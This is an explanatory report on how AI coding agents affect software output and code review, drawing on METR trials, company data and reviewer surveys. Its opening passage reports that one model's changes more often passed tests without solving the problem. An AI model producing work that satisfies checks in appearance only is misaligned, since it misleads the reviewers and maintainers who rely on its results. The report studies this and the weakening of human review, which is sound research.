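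Maintainers' objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

The jobs were small: the human versions changed about 17 lines on average, and a larger change gives a reviewer more to object to. METR also told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a real project might not do. All five models are now more than a year old, so the rejection rate is probably lower today. But even Claude Fable 5.2 scored just under 50% on FrontierCode 2.0, so plenty of work probably still needs correcting.

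### Security flaws in generated code

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares changes by five coding agents with changes by people in popular repositories. The agents' changes contained security smells no more often than the human changes did. A security smell is a pattern, such as a password written directly into the code, that often accompanies a weakness.

The differences between agents were much larger. Smells involving passwords and other credentials were about four times as common in one agent's changes as in another's. Compared with the same baseline, the odds that a project later reverted a change were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. Claude Code's changes had more smells than the other agents' changes, but their median size was also about eight times that of the other groups' changes, so size may explain the difference.

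These results are reassuring about supervised agents in well-maintained projects. The paper suggests that agents may write conservative code, or that the people directing them may choose small, well-defined tasks. Neither would protect someone who asks for a complete web application and publishes it without review.

Counting code smells also misses design weaknesses. The photo program's server could delete any file a visitor names without any single line of code looking suspicious. To find that kind of fault, someone has to consider what an attacker could do, which can take a lot of work, as it did after Bun's port.

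### When an assistant saves time

Using an assistant pays if asking, reviewing and the expected rework take less time than doing the job:

`a + r + p × w < T`

Here *a* is the time spent asking, *r* the time spent reviewing, *p* the chance that the result needs rework, *w* the time the rework takes, and *T* the time the job takes by hand.

Suppose the restore button would take the owner six hours. Asking takes half an hour and reviewing an hour and a half. If there is a 30% chance of four hours' rework, the expected total is:

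`0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2 hours`

The assistant saves 2.8 hours on average. If the result is unusable 80% of the time and the owner then has to do the whole job by hand, the total is:

`0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 hours`

Using the assistant now adds 0.8 hours of work. With a six-hour repair, the owner breaks even when two thirds of the attempts fail (4 / 6). In the first example, the assistant would save time as long as reviewing took less than 4.3 hours.

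No job takes exactly the average time. In the first example, seven jobs in ten take two hours each, and the other three take six hours each, the same as by hand. In the second, two jobs in ten take two hours each, and the other eight take eight hours each. Someone who remembers the quick successes may believe the assistant saves time overall when it doesn't.

The simple version of the rule leaves out the time spent reviewing handwritten code and fixing faults that reviewers miss. If a colleague would spend an hour reviewing the owner's own version, the job takes seven hours by hand, and the saving in the first example grows from 2.8 hours to 3.8. The second example still loses time, because the version the owner writes after a failure also needs that hour of review (0.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 × 7 = 7.6 hours). If the assistant's version is two percentage points more likely to hide a fault that takes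 100 hours to fix, the expected time in the first example rises from 3.2 hours to 5.2.

Review time also depends on who is available, because a Rust port, a manual and a Polish translation each need a different kind of reviewer.

An author who submits an agent's work without reading it saves time but leaves the checking to the reviewer. In a survey of reviewers in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, and 25.9% called them a major one.

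### What timed trials found

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial to measure AI's net effect on how long development tasks take. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, a result Willison quoted at the time. The developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, so people's own impressions are a poor way to estimate the time AI saves.

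That trial is now out of date, and METR started another in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR concluded that the new data were unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Both choices removed the work AI would have helped with most, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to define.

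*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated that AI sped developers up by 6% overall. The estimate was 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially, so their predictions were of some use, and 25% for the developer who gained most. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

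### More code and slower approval

Company records cover far more people than a trial can. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) study hundreds of companies that use Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. They measure output mainly by the number of resolved issues. An issue is an entry in a work-tracking program for a fault or a feature, and it counts as resolved once the code is in use.

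The two Harvard economists have revised the paper as more data came in. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports the figures from the version of November 14. These are the changes after a company adopted coding agents:

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 718 | 655 |
| Data through | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
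| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | Small increase, not significant | +13.7%, borderline significant |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

The August version ruled out an increase in resolved issues of more than 12%, but the November estimate is above that limit, so the paper no longer supports the claim that agents add no output. The newer data cover five more months, when companies had better models, but the set of companies also changed, and the published totals don't separate the two effects.

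Output still grew much less than code, and the records suggest that review is the main reason. In the November version, changes waited 59.9% longer for a review to start, reviews took 58.5% longer, and reviewers left 38.6% more comments per change. In the August version, reviewers also sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Both *r* and *p* in the formula therefore increased.

The 56.1% can't be used directly in the formula, because a change can wait overnight without anyone working on it. Chen and Stratton's labor estimates fit the formula better. They estimate that coding work fell by 22.7% and reviewing work rose by 43.4%.

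That extra reviewing may have kept quality steady, since the number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff had expected overloaded teams to approve changes without reading them, and now accepts that the typical company in these data reads more carefully than that. But companies that pay to analyze their engineering may be more disciplined than most, and bug reports don't measure outages. One engineer the economists interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve such code.

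In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found that the gains shrank between writing code and releasing it, in this case among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Three generations of AI tools together increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%.

### Whether agents caused the slowdown

Chen and Stratton couldn't assign agents to companies at random, so they compared companies that adopted agents at different times. If one company starts using agents in March and another hasn't yet, the economists compare how much each changed over the following months. Anything that affects both companies equally, such as a seasonal lull, cancels out.

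This comparison works only if the two companies would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of a company's purchase of agents often depends on how long security checks, legal approval and small trials take, which has little to do with how fast the company is growing. That is plausible, but a company might also buy agents just as it begins a large, difficult project, which would produce more code and slower reviews even if nobody used the agents.

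Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their repositories with 228 developers whose repositories had no agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so agents in a developer's own repository don't explain the change.

Reviews got faster in the open-source projects Awan studied and slower in the companies covered by the Jellyfish data. Both results can be true because the settings differ, but it's risky to assume that a pattern found in one setting holds in the other.

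The number of resolved issues is an imperfect measure of output, because correcting one Polish label and building the whole restore feature could each count as one issue. If agents led companies to take on bigger issues, the count would understate their progress. The August version tests whether issues got bigger by predicting from each one how long an engineer would need to resolve it, and finds no change in the average predicted time.

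That check can't show whether the work was worth doing. A feature that nobody uses counts as much as one that customers had wanted for years. Experiments and small tools may never appear in the tracker, although agents make them much easier to build. The data also record when a company adopted agents but not how much its developers use them, so the estimates average over heavy and light users.

### What reviewers say about the work

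Newman and colleagues' survey suggests why reviews take longer. Each row of this table shows how many developers said that something happened in at least half of cases, and how many thought it had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI:

| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
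| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked needed context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

Descriptions of changes have improved, which is consistent with Awan's finding that they became 76.8% longer after developers adopted agents, but developers seem to understand the changes they submit less well. An agent can clearly explain code that the person submitting it has never read, so a good description is no longer much evidence that the submitter has checked the work.

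Reviewers used to save time by trusting colleagues with a good record. One developer said that every change now needs as much scrutiny as an intern's, because reviewers can no longer tell from the author's skill how carefully anyone looked at the code. In the survey, 71% said their reviewing had shifted toward larger matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

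These are opinions from one company that sells AI coding tools, and only about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. Developers with strong feelings may have been more likely to reply. The interviewees had unusually heavy review loads, and in the wider survey some of their complaints, such as authors ignoring comments, were less common than before.

### AI reviewers and the workload

Of the survey respondents, 82% had used AI to review code, and 78% of those asked about its effects said it improved the quality of their reviews. Yet people who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than people who didn't. This is probably because overloaded reviewers turn to AI, and the survey can't show how they would have managed without it.

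AI review creates extra work because someone has to check each comment. More than half of the respondents (54%) said that AI comments missed important problems at least half the time, and 35% said that the comments were inaccurate at least that often. One developer described code authors introducing new faults by following comments that sounded sensible but were wrong.

A reviewing agent can also make the same wrong assumption as the agent that wrote the code. If an agent wrote the photo program's restore button on the assumption that "Removed" should keep a copy forever, the same model with the same context will probably approve it. Running several passes or several agents was the most highly rated way to make AI review more accurate, though interviewees said the agents sometimes found the same problems.

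*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a LeadDev survey in which 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. The survey had only 377 respondents, and its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

Microsoft's developers most often said it would help to expect authors to review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else. Nearly as many chose giving reviewers the reason for the change, and the next most common choice was writing down what experienced developers know about the code. The study didn't measure whether any of these practices reduced errors or saved time.

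### Whether review will be automated too

Some companies have begun to take people out of review. Newman and colleagues mention OpenAI and StrongDM, which have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM's instructions to its agents forbid human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studies a company that ordered its staff to double their output. According to Newman and colleagues, AI review largely replaced human review there. By contrast, Debian, which maintains a version of Linux, and the security organization OWASP require a person to review every change.

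The argument for automation is that agents could be given much of what reviewers know. The owner of the photo program can write down why only exact copies count as duplicates, and an AI reviewer can then reject any change that matches photos by appearance. Developers at Microsoft said that such written rules improved both the code agents wrote and the reviews they gave. Models are also improving at the qualities maintainers care about. An AI reviewer doesn't tire, so it could read every line of a change too large for a person to read in full.

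The opposing case starts with Chen and Stratton's data, in which 79.1% of companies had AI review tools by November but people still did most of the reviews. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A company can't quickly hire people with that knowledge, and much of it may never have been written down.

In an interview with MIT Sloan, Demirer expects AI to clear bottlenecks as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. Code review often depends on such knowledge, so the disagreement is largely about how much of it people can write down. A past decision is fairly easy to record, but a preference is harder when the owner discovers it only on seeing the restore button and realizing that the family won't understand it. Written rules can also mislead. One Microsoft developer found that agents treated old habits in the code as strict requirements.

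People also learn the system by reviewing changes to it. One interviewee didn't want to fully automate review because reading changes was the main way to keep up with the product. If a company stops human review, it may have nobody left who can tell when the automatic reviewer is wrong. The survey only partly supports this worry. Most respondents (62%) said reviews felt less like a chance to mentor the author, but respondents were divided on whether reviewing had become less useful for understanding the code.

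None of these studies compares the results of changes approved by people with those of changes approved by AI alone, which would be the most important evidence. Chen and Stratton estimate only how the speed of review affects software output. In their simulation, as Woodruff reports it, output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps improving at its current pace, and 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. Those figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the size of the gap gives companies a strong reason to speed up review. Woodruff points out that a company can shorten approval times by making changes smaller and easier to understand, or by letting more of them through unread, and that the recorded times would look the same either way.
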